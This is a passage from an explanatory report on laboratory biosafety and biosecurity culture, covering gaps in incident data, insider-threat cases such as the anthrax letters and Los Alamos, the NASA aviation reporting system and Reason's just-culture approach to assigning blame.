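Nobody knows the rate of laboratory accidents in the United States, because there are no good figures for the number of accidents or the amount of work done. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) found no standard national system for recording incidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, or even a reliable count of the laboratories. When the Chemical Safety Board reported on Texas Tech, it had gathered about 120 university laboratory accidents since 2001, but this collection was preliminary and not a complete count.

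Some events do enter official records, because laboratories that work with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins must report any release or possible exposure. In February 2026, for example, NIH's laboratory in Montana reported a possible exposure to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus after someone changing animal cages found a hole in a glove, according to Mountain Journal. Laboratories filed 193 release reports in 2018, according to Haines and Gronvall. That number greatly overstates how many people were in danger, because it includes cases such as a vial dropped inside a sealed laboratory where everyone was fully protected, but it leaves out every laboratory that works only with less regulated organisms.

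Official counts also depend on people's willingness to report. If one laboratory reports 60% of its 20 incidents in a year and another reports 10% of its 40, the public record shows 12 incidents at the first and 4 at the second, so the safer laboratory looks three times as dangerous. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were reluctant to share information partly for this reason. The institutions also feared press coverage and had no agreed definition of what to report.

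Serious accidents can stay hidden too. In 1979, an anthrax accident at a laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed 66 people, and an official cover-up delayed confirmation for 15 years (Resnik, 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The SARS virus escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the 2003–2004 epidemic, infecting nine people and killing one. Health authorities were already looking for SARS, whereas a laboratory infection with a common virus could easily pass for an ordinary illness.

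The lack of data has affected policy. NIH hired Ritterson and Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, to estimate the risk of an accident in gain-of-function research. The company could compare the risks of different experiments but could not estimate how likely an accident was. It concluded that human error contributed most to the risk. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail.

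Yet the company had almost no measurements of how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories. The only direct source it found was a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For most other errors it borrowed rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Virologists in thick gloves may well fumble pipettes at a different rate than nuclear operators misread dials, and nobody has measured the difference. The finding that people fail more often than fans is plausible, but the factor of 30 is no more reliable than the borrowed rates.

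Ritterson and Casagrande recommend a no-fault register like the one in American aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same error, but United had warned only its own pilots. The government then set up a national reporting system, and by about 2015 the accident rate had fallen to roughly a third of its early-1970s level. Aircraft and training also improved, so the register accounts for only part of the fall. But the TWA crash shows that a warning kept inside one organisation does not protect people elsewhere. CDC's anthrax laboratory also had a warning, in 2006.

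### How safety staff close the gap

Laboratory practice rarely matches the rules exactly, yet most days end without an accident. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey, whose criticism of safety culture came up earlier, studied how safety staff deal with this gap at an American research university, which they call Eastern University. They spent years there, watching safety staff at work and interviewing people involved, as the university built a new system for managing environmental, health and safety rules.

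*Governing the Gap* (2011) argues that some distance between rules and practice is unavoidable, and that the best safety staff manage it through their relationships with other people, which it calls "relational regulation". These staff talk openly about where practice departs from the rules, ask questions well beyond their own job descriptions, and put together the different explanations they hear from scientists, administrators and maintenance crews. They then find an arrangement that serves the rule's purpose and is acceptable to the laboratory.

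If an inspector keeps finding waste bottles without labels, issuing a citation each month would satisfy the procedure. An inspector who works relationally might ask around and learn that the labels are kept in an office that is locked at five, while the students work until nine. Moving the labels would do more to fix the problem than another citation. At UCLA, such an inspector would have gone back after 5 December to ask why people were still not wearing lab coats.

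In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising compared two groups of safety specialists in one university and found that doing menial jobs in the laboratories helped specialists get researchers to comply. The radiation specialists still did these jobs themselves, so they knew the people and the rooms, and researchers tended to go along with their requests. The biosafety specialists had passed such jobs to others and had more trouble getting compliance.

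The fieldwork gives a convincing picture of how good safety staff work, but it did not measure whether their laboratories had fewer accidents. An accommodation can also go wrong if it lets a limit rise gradually. It is safest when it changes only how the laboratory meets the limit.

### Compliance or infrastructure?

Gillum and Vogel (2026) argue that institutions across the United States treat biosafety as paperwork when they should treat it like cybersecurity or financial control, as something that keeps important work running. Their white paper, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, was published by a research centre at the University of Kent and draws on surveys, interviews and a two-day meeting of biosafety professionals in Arizona.

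Gillum and Vogel argue that when rules are vague and keep changing, people choose the decision easiest to defend to an inspector, which may not be the safest. Formal oversight happens at approval, at inspections and after accidents, but much of the risk arises in between, as the work changes. Biosafety officers may notice these changes but soften or delay a warning, because colleagues may see them as obstructive. Gillum and Vogel doubt that talk of culture will help unless institutions also change reporting lines and budgets. They want officers to be involved when researchers design a project, and to have the independence and authority to stop work that nobody can make safe.

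The Texas Tech case supports the point about authority, since inspectors there could see problems but could not make professors fix them. The argument that regulators should trust local judgment more is harder to accept. The people who used an unvalidated method on anthrax were local experts at one of the country's leading public health agencies, and a distant reviewer with a checklist might have asked for the missing validation. Biosafety professionals also have an obvious interest in a proposal that would give them more money and power, and the paper has no data on whether institutions that already work this way have fewer accidents.

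NIH's draft biosafety policy takes a partly similar approach. It is intended to strengthen institutional biosafety committees while removing "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, 2026). Stronger committees would help most if they also had staff to visit laboratories between approvals.

### The pattern across the cases

| Case | Earlier warning | Who could have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA fire | Inspectors found people without coats two months before | The principal investigator and the university |
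| Texas Tech explosion | Two near misses in the same research groups | Two principal investigators, the university and the funder |
| CDC anthrax exposure | The laboratory sent out live anthrax in 2006 | Laboratory supervisors and CDC's leaders |
| Fort Detrick halt | An incident the previous November, according to one official | The facility's director and NIH |

In each case, somebody apparently had a warning in time, but it either stayed with the people who already knew or reached someone who had no duty to act on it. Having several responsible parties made this worse, because each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem. The extreme example is the smallpox vials, which were in a room that one agency owned and another used.

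Procedures also existed in the three best-documented cases, but they failed for different reasons. The UCLA laboratory had a rule about lab coats that nobody enforced. Texas Tech's limit of 100 milligrams existed mainly in the minds of the two professors. The CDC laboratory had a method for killing bacteria, but nobody had checked that it worked on anthrax, so more training on the rules would have done little there. An organisation therefore needs to find out why people are not following a procedure, or why following it does not protect them, before it chooses a remedy.

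These cases cannot show how dangerous each weakness is, because investigators study laboratories that have had accidents, whereas the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records. Many other laboratories in 2008 probably had missing lab coats and overdue corrections but never had a fire. Even so, an overdue correction is easy to find and usually cheap to fix. A university can list its open inspection findings, assign each one to a named person, and decide who will stop the work if the deadline passes.

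## Can one culture serve both safety and security?

Managers of hazardous sites sometimes claim that good safety management also covers security. Many precautions do serve both purposes. An accurate inventory helps reveal both spills and thefts, and people who question odd events may catch either. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers used skills they had developed for safety to clear the sky of aircraft quickly during an attack.

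HRO research gives little support to the stronger claim that safety management is enough for security. The classic HROs prepared mainly for error and much less for sabotage by a colleague. They decided which events they must never allow and worked backwards to the conditions that could cause them.

### Adversaries adapt

After the September 2001 attacks, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door. The door worked as designed and kept the captain out while the co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

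Accidents do not adapt to defences as adversaries do. Publishing a pump's failure rate will not make the pump fail more often, but a thief who sees managers' ranking of a site's weakest points learns where to break in. He may even prefer the last point on the list, because the managers have probably spent the least on guarding it. Weak signals are also less dependable in security. A worn bearing heats up whether or not anyone is watching, but a saboteur hides his preparations and may leave false clues.

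Additional protection can create new risks too, as Scott Sagan argued about backups in the nuclear forces. Hiring more guards, for example, gives more people access to the site. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, and Sagan later cited a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

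### Openness, trust and exits

After a safety incident, nuclear operators find the root cause and share the lessons through bodies such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for nuclear security. The IAEA's guide to security culture explains why such sharing is hard to copy. In a safety culture everyone is expected to share information openly, while in a security culture it is restricted to authorised people who need to know. This restriction has a drawback, because carrier crews and air traffic controllers relied on people knowing what was happening well beyond their own jobs.

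Safety reporting also depends on trust. The sailor who reported a lost tool expected his superiors to believe that he had lost it by accident. A security officer has to consider that the sailor might have left it in an engine on purpose. If the officer treats every report as a possible crime, people will stop reporting, but if nobody considers sabotage, a saboteur can pass off damage as a mistake.

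Physical barriers cause the most familiar conflict. A locked door that protects a virus collection can trap a technician in a fire or delay her rescuers. An exit that opens freely from the inside and sounds an alarm solves most of this problem, but an insider could still set off the fire alarm and carry a sample out with the crowd. The laboratory can check its samples after the evacuation, before work restarts, so that the check doesn't delay anyone's escape.

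### The IAEA's model of security culture

The IAEA's four-layer model of nuclear security culture adapts Schein's layered view of culture. The table's third column applies each layer to an imaginary virus collection.

| Layer | What the IAEA includes | What it might mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | A credible threat exists, and security is important | Staff accept that somebody, possibly a colleague, might want to steal a sample |
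| Principles | Motivation, leadership, commitment and responsibility, professionalism and competence, learning and improvement | The director signs the freezer log like everyone else |
| Management systems | 17 characteristics, including clear roles, information security and continual checks of trustworthiness | The laboratory cancels a person's access on the day they leave |
| Behaviour | 13 characteristics, eight for leaders and five for staff, including vigilance and adherence to procedures | A student reports a missing vial the same afternoon |

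The agency also has a Harmonised Safety Culture Model, which describes the traits and attributes that people can observe where safety culture is strong, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. Both cultures value a questioning attitude, careful work and good communication. The security model differs most in its bottom layer, the belief in a credible threat. Few engineers doubt that equipment breaks, but scientists may doubt that the security threat is real because many have never knowingly met a thief or a spy. The security model also includes continual checks on whether staff are trustworthy.

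The two cultures also rank their aims differently. The IAEA's definition of safety culture makes safety an overriding priority. Its security guide gives security high priority too, even over operational demands, but leaves senior managers to settle conflicts between safety, security and operations according to the overall risk. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide, preferably before an emergency.

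Staff may accept one culture without the other. The IAEA observes that most nuclear workers now see safety as their own responsibility, but that people without explicit security duties may leave security to others. Bunn saw something similar at a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s. Staff leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, work next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the institute switched it off that day, and anyone who worked there knew that a theft was less likely to be detected then.

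In 2023 two advisory groups, one for safety and one for security, argued in the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* that separate cultures were useful while security was catching up, but that operators now need a single, integrated culture. Safety and security both aim to protect people, society and the environment, and the same leaders are responsible for both, which is a good reason for common leadership and training. The groups acknowledge, however, that security still needs more secrecy and stricter checks on staff, so an integrated culture would have to teach people when each set of rules applies.

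### Why organisations miss insiders

An insider has access, authority and knowledge that an outsider lacks, according to the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats*. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's database to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

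They think organisations miss insiders partly because they take pride in their staff's loyalty. After the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in June 1984, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi received death threats, and her security chief prepared for attackers from outside. Other officials wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, because removing people of one religion from her house would contradict her claim to be secular. Two of the guards killed her that October. The case is a strong warning against assuming loyalty, but the officials' plan was crude, since it would have treated every loyal Sikh guard as a potential assassin.

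Background checks offer limited protection. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear plant before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Honest people can also be coerced. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers held both managers' families hostage. The two-person rule failed because the same gang was threatening both managers, so neither could independently check the other.

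Organisations can fail to act even on obvious warnings. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years. Removing him would have been long and difficult, his official evaluations were all positive, and officers at his previous post knew that someone else would soon be responsible for him. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism force knew about his emails to a foreign extremist, but each thought the other was monitoring the emails.

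Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure, in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. This figure is easy to misuse because it covers only people who went on to commit sabotage and does not show how many harmless employees had also worried a colleague.

The same study found that 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work and an end to bullying by managers. These measures are cheap and do not require anyone to identify a future saboteur. They also help safety, because resentful staff are less likely to report a hazard. Fair treatment is therefore the best candidate for a practice both cultures can share without conflict.

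Insiders can weaken security without meaning any harm. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras used to check them had been broken for months. Guards heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. Researchers who stop checking a faulty gas alarm behave in much the same way, and in both cases the remedy is to repair the alarm.

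### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring him to trial.

The evidence against Ivins remains disputed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewing the FBI's science concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, but the case never went to trial. Resnik therefore writes that Ivins "allegedly" sent the letters.

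Bunn and Sagan consider Ivins the likely sender and think he probably did not intend to kill. They suggest that he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat, and therefore in the vaccine he had helped develop. If they are right, screening for sympathy with terrorists would not have identified him, because he apparently wanted attention for his own research. Most scientists want more attention for their field, so this motive is almost useless as a warning sign.

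In 2002, before the FBI had named a suspect, Congress passed laws controlling who may possess, use and transfer the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

### What reliability programmes check, and what they cost

A personnel reliability programme continually checks whether people with access to the most dangerous materials are fit and trustworthy enough to keep that access. The IAEA's security guide recommends matching the checks to each role and repeating them when appropriate. They should cover people at every level, including contractors, temporary staff and visitors. Reviewers look for drug or alcohol abuse, mental illness, violence and criminal behaviour, and managers learn to recognise signs of trouble that appear between reviews.

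Some of this protects against accidents as well, since an intoxicated technician is dangerous whatever her loyalties. But security needs more, because a large gambling debt may have no effect on how well someone handles a pipette and still give a criminal a way to put pressure on them.

The results need careful handling because most of the people flagged are likely to be harmless. Suppose a laboratory employs 5,000 people, five of them dangerous, and its checks flag 90% of the dangerous people and 5% of everyone else. The checks will flag four or five dangerous people and about 250 harmless ones, so only about 2% of those flagged are a threat. Real programmes have different error rates, but the pattern will be similar wherever dangerous insiders are rare, and managers who treat each flag as an accusation will wrong many people.

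The programme can also discourage people from telling the truth. A researcher who thinks that a diagnosis of depression will cost her access, and perhaps her job, has a strong reason not to see a doctor. Her colleagues may protect her by saying nothing. She then does hazardous work while unwell, and her managers do not know. Managers can reduce this risk by moving her temporarily to other duties on full pay, and by promising that seeking treatment will not in itself end her access. They also have to keep that promise, because staff will notice how colleagues who ask for help are treated.

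### Los Alamos, 1999 to 2006

Los Alamos National Laboratory had several security scandals before its director shut it down in 2004. In 1999 it dismissed the scientist Wen Ho Lee over security violations during an espionage investigation. Lee pleaded guilty to one felony, according to the Sun Journal, and was never charged with espionage. The judge apologised for how the government had treated him. In December 2003 the laboratory halted some work because it could not find ten disks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

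In the summer of 2004 a laser partially blinded an undergraduate at Los Alamos, and two more disks of classified data appeared to be missing. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work except critical activities. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) quotes him blaming "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them. The laboratory suspended 23 people.

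The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the shutdown. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk and restarted them in stages:

| Risk | Activities | When almost all had restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work | 341 | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | November 2004 |
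| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | February 2005 |

Nobody knows exactly what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, leaving out most support costs. The federal agency responsible for it put the upper limit at $370 million, but counted a whole unit as idle until all its activities had resumed. GAO could not calculate a better figure because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on the shutdown. Almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by autumn 2005, according to their managers.

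Many scientists were furious. In Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004), the theoretical physicist Brad Lee Holian said that he and a colleague had compared safety records during the shutdown and found that Los Alamos had outperformed comparable laboratories since 2000. He thought a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but not two months. The federal manager on site told GAO that safety culture was less rigorous there than at other Energy Department facilities. Both could be right, because an organisation can have a good safety record and a weak safety culture, as BP did when its injury rate fell before the Texas City accident.

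Investigators then established that the two missing disks had never existed and that staff had only recorded bar codes for them, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*. The laboratory might have discovered this within days, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that two employees had signed an inventory sheet confirming that the disks were there, although nobody had done an inventory. The laboratory dismissed both employees.

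Teams found real problems during the shutdown, listing more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which they had to deal with before work could restart. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 staffed vaults. Having fewer disks in fewer places was probably the most useful result, because it made them easier to count and removed part of the hazard instead of relying on people to be more careful.

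The way Nanos enforced the rules was less suited to finding the truth. Anyone who admitted in July to signing a form without counting would have done so during a purge. A laboratory should punish false records, but it also needs to make it easy for people to correct them early. Nanos also treated a laser accident and an inventory error as the same failure of character, though the accident called for better control of the beam and the inventory error for better records.

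The government cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory by $5.8 million, according to SpaceWar. In June 2006 a consortium that included the university took over. That year a contract employee illegally removed classified information, which GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes as the latest in almost a decade of high-profile incidents. Neither the shutdown nor the change of management had solved the problem, though the shutdown may still have had some effect.

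### Arrangements that reduce the conflict

In joint risk reviews, safety and security staff meet before either group changes a lock, an alarm or a procedure. The IAEA's advisory groups give the example of deciding which parts of a nuclear plant most need protection from sabotage. Safety engineers know which equipment would cause a disaster if it failed, and security staff know how somebody might reach it. A laboratory could review a new door the same way, by asking one person to plan an escape through it and another to plan a theft. If they cannot agree on a design, a named senior manager decides and records the reason.

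Organisations can also share what happened without revealing how to repeat it. Bunn and Sagan want operators to analyse security incidents in depth and circulate as much as secrecy allows. Los Alamos could have told other laboratories that staff had recorded bar codes for disks that did not exist and then signed for them without looking. This would have helped anyone who kept an inventory, without revealing where the vaults were or what the disks might have contained. A reviewer who removes such details should still leave in the mistakes that embarrass managers.

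Finally, staff need separate channels for concerns about a process and concerns about a person. Anyone should be able to report a faulty lock or a confusing form openly, with protection for honest mistakes, and see what the organisation did about it. A worry about a colleague needs a confidential channel outside that colleague's chain of command, with trained staff who check the facts and hear the colleague's side. If one channel handled both, people would hesitate to report a broken freezer for fear of starting an investigation of whoever used it last.

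At first, it may be unclear whether an event is a safety or a security matter. A hole in a protective suit may come from wear, or another researcher may have made it deliberately, as one official alleged at Fort Detrick. Whoever finds it should report it as a safety problem straight away, without having to accuse anyone. The safety officer can then take the suit out of use, keep it as evidence and pass the case to security if the hole looks deliberate.

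## How is a safety and security culture built?

A researcher who finds a hole in her protective suit is more likely to report it if she expects someone to deal with the cause without punishing her. Her expectations depend largely on what happened to colleagues who reported something, so managers can change them by handling the next report well. The British psychologist James Reason argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that organisations build a safety culture through practical measures like this, not through anything like a religious conversion. In his view, managers can change practices much more easily than values. He added in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that people who start to act differently may come to think differently.

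### Reason's four components

Reason's aim is an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system know what currently makes it safe or dangerous. For most purposes he treats this as the same thing as a safety culture. It has four components:

- **Reporting.** People report their own errors and near misses.
- **Justice.** People trust that honest reports will not bring punishment, and know which behaviour will. Reason calls this a just culture.
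- **Flexibility.** Control can shift to whoever knows the problem best, as it does on an aircraft carrier.
- **Learning.** The organisation draws the right conclusions from its information and makes the changes they call for.

Each component depends on the others. If a laboratory suspends the first student who reports a spill, the next student will clean up quietly, and the safety committee will learn nothing from it. If the laboratory punishes nobody but never fixes what is reported, people will stop reporting because it wastes their time. A technician's prompt report of a failing pump does little good if only an absent professor can change the day's plan. Justice also depends on learning, because managers cannot tell an honest mistake from a reckless one until somebody has found out why it happened.

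### How American aviation collects reports

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System after the 1974 TWA crash near Washington. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can use it to report a hazard or their own mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

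According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to call the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip and return it to the reporter as proof of filing. They keep no copy and delete anything else in the report that could identify the people involved, so NASA no longer has a record of who filed it.

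The FAA does not ask NASA for these reports or use them to penalise anyone. It may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong height. It can then record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
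- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents go to the crash investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA. The names stay on these reports, so a pilot cannot escape the consequences of a crash by filing one.

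NASA returns lessons to users in several ways. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as an incorrect chart, NASA alerts someone who can correct it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymous accounts and a database anyone can search. Reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical points in a flight.

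NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, can act on reports only through other organisations, so it cannot order an airport to repair anything. The FAA cautions that nobody investigates or verifies most of the reports. Dekker and Laursen find little evidence that learning increases with reporting.

A single organisation can run a similar scheme. British Airways required flight crews to report safety events under their own names, but promised to consider discipline only where someone took a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. Reason says the number of reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The airline also sent pilots a confidential questionnaire about human error. The first version asked whether they had made a "slip" or a "mistake" and had them tick boxes for the causes. Pilots disliked its negative tone and did not understand the technical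 terms, so in 1995 the airline switched to open questions in plain language and left the classifying to trained analysts.

Laboratories would find anonymity harder to protect than aviation does. Reason notes that a national aviation reporting system has to remove the date, flight number and airline as well as the names. So few laboratories work with Ebola in monkeys that specialists might identify one from a report of a bite, even without such details. A reporting system for such a small field would have to rely less on anonymity and more on a firm promise not to punish honest reporters.

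### Deciding who deserves blame

That promise cannot cover everything. Reason rejects a "no-blame" culture because colleagues usually know who habitually takes reckless risks, and they lose faith in managers who let it continue. He proposed a series of questions for separating such people from the much larger number who make honest mistakes:

1. **Did the person intend the harm?** If so, it is a matter for the police or for security staff.
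2. **Were alcohol, drugs or illness involved?** Drug abuse counts heavily against someone, but a medical condition may be a mitigating factor.
3. **Did the person knowingly break a safety rule?** If so, was the rule available, intelligible, correct and possible to follow? Breaking a workable rule may be reckless, but if the rule was unworkable, most of the responsibility lies with the organisation.
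4. **Would a peer have done the same?** This is the substitution test, devised by the airline captain Neil Johnston. If a colleague with similar training would probably have acted the same way, blame is inappropriate. If not, poor training or inexperience may still explain the error.
5. **Has the person made similar errors before?** Someone who passes the substitution test but has a history of unsafe acts may need training or counselling.

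Suppose a technician heats tubes of dangerous bacteria to kill them. Her protocol requires the tubes to stay in the containment laboratory for 48 hours while she checks whether anything grows from a sample. She moves them to an ordinary laboratory after 20 hours. Some of the bacteria are still alive, and three colleagues need antibiotics.

The technician did not intend any harm, and she was sober and well. She knowingly broke the rule, and a manager who asked nothing further would discipline her. But the only incubator for the test had been broken until the day before, and the principal investigator had booked an expensive instrument for that afternoon and told her not to miss the slot. She could not follow the rule without disobeying her supervisor. Two other technicians admit that they moved tubes early the last time the incubator broke. Judged by Reason's questions, the organisation is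 mainly at fault. It should buy a second incubator, stop booking the instrument before the test is complete, and find the tubes that the other two technicians moved.

Now suppose that the incubator was working, the booking was for the following week and her colleagues always waited. If she moved the tubes early to save herself a weekend trip, she may have been reckless. Neither version's answer would change if all the bacteria had turned out to be dead, because under the procedure the answer depends on her conduct, not on the outcome.

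The substitution test excuses any bad habit a whole group shares. That is fair to the individual, but somebody then has to ask who allowed the habit to develop. In a small laboratory, it would help to consult peers from another group. The principal investigator should not judge the case alone, since his own deadline is part of it.

England's National Health Service has changed the order of the questions. NHS England's *A just culture guide*, which replaced a decision tree derived from Reason's work, began by asking about deliberate harm (copy released by the NHS trust EPUT). Its successor, *Being fair tool* (2025), begins with the substitution test. Managers may use it only after an investigation of the wider system has begun and raised concerns about an individual, and a safety specialist and a personnel specialist must apply it together. In the first version of the technician's case, they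 would probably stop at the first question. This order suits organisations where most incidents are honest mistakes, because frightened staff are not first asked whether they meant to cause harm.

### A just culture for high-risk biology

*Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the US government use this approach to oversee the riskiest life science research: dual-use research and work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The proposal has four parts.

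Enforcement would begin with cooperation, such as helping a laboratory find the root cause of a problem, and would escalate to fines and other penalties if the laboratory refused, delayed or kept failing. Reckless or deliberate misconduct would bring immediate penalties. Canada's biosafety regulator already takes a similar approach. A national system would collect reports of incidents and near misses without punishing the people who sent them, and would accept anonymous reports if officials could authenticate them.

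The government would also give researchers advice on request, with legal protection for those who followed it. A federal advisory board was meant to advise on difficult experiments, but the government consulted it on only a handful of projects, after the research was finished. The government removed this role from the board's charter in 2012. The last part is outreach, including visiting sites and publishing laboratory incidents. The University of Texas Medical Branch has published all potential exposures in its research laboratories since 2002.

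Snyder and colleagues' proposal is sensible, but it would give no protection in cases of negligence, which could undermine it. The aviation waiver, by contrast, covers inadvertent violations, which can include careless ones. A researcher who has made a mistake cannot know whether officials will later call it negligent, and so may not report it. The July 2026 federal rules give researchers another reason to keep quiet, because they penalise investigators who fail to recognise prohibited research.

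### What leaders control

Staff learn what their leaders value from what those leaders reward. Reason's best example is the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, when Britain faced no major war and captains won promotion largely for how brightly their ships shone. Crews took watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they no longer kept out water. The promotion system encouraged captains to make their ships easier to sink, though none of them wanted to. A university that promotes professors only for their papers should expect safety to suffer in a similar way.

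Leaders also shape the culture through what they ask about. A principal investigator who opens every group meeting by asking for new results, and mentions safety only after an accident, teaches the group that results matter more than safety. She could instead ask each week what nearly went wrong, starting with a mistake of her own, which takes five minutes. She then has to pay for the repairs that the answers call for, because the question soon becomes a ritual if nothing is ever repaired.

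Whom an organisation spares from punishment matters as much as whom it punishes. Mark Chassin and Jerod Loeb of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, argued in *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013) that hospitals too often punish staff for blameless errors while failing to deal fairly with blameworthy ones. In a 2012 survey covering 1,128 hospitals, an average of 65% of respondents worried that their mistakes were going into their personnel files. Chassin and Loeb want the same disciplinary standards for everyone, whatever their seniority. In a laboratory, this means that a scientist who brings in large grants must lose access for the same conduct as a technician.

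### Training and motivation

Most laboratories respond to a safety problem with more training. Greene, Palmer and Relman argue in *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* that training teaches people how to manage risk but doesn't make them want to. Motivation matters most when nobody is watching or no rule exists yet, such as when a scientist works alone at the weekend or notices that her new technique could make a virus more dangerous.

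Surveys suggest that motivation is often weak. At an annual conference of laboratory scientists and safety staff, almost half of each group named competing priorities as a barrier to better safety, and apathy was the second most common answer. In another survey, 15% to 30% of laboratory scientists thought safety rules reduced their productivity or interfered with discovery. In three studies, 25% to 38% of researchers said they had been in a laboratory accident and not reported it. People tend to make themselves look good in such surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

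Greene and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each of three problems.

One proposal for improving relations between scientists and safety staff is the listening tour. A biosafety officer visits a group's regular meeting, promises that the visit is not an audit, and asks the scientists to explain the risks in their field and how to make safety rules less of a burden. People often find their own arguments more persuasive than someone else's, so a scientist who explains why a hazard matters may convince herself that it does. The University of Wisconsin–Madison makes such friendly visits, and its staff say that later dealings go more smoothly. The officer should decide beforehand how to respond if somebody describes a serious danger, because she could not ignore it but would lose the group's trust by treating it as a violation.

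To address insider threats, organisations could present watching out for colleagues as a form of support. Few scientists want to inform on one another, but many would ask a stressed visitor whether he needs help, or tell him about a counselling service. This could reduce accidents as well as sabotage. It will work only if people believe that the service exists to help them, and they will soon stop believing it if counsellors pass what they hear to security.

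One suggestion for research that others could misuse is to make asking about the risks a normal part of being a responsible scientist. Scientists may privately favour this without knowing how many of their colleagues agree, so a professional society could survey its members and publish the results. Scientists already submit their papers to peer review, and could come to see a review of the risks in the same way. Many assume that managing this kind of risk means banning the work, and people tend to play down a problem if they dislike the only solution they can think of. Pointing out milder options, such as changing the design of an experiment, may therefore also help.

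These ideas come mostly from other fields. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to change behaviour have a history of flops and failed replications, and they advise testing each idea on a small scale first. They also warn that a good induction course may achieve nothing in a group whose principal investigator ignores the rules.

### Why people do not stop the work

Even a motivated person may not use stop-work authority if colleagues or superiors might hold it against them. A doctoral student may formally have the same right to stop work as a sailor on a flight deck, but she is not protected as he is, because she needs a reference from the person whose experiment she interrupts.

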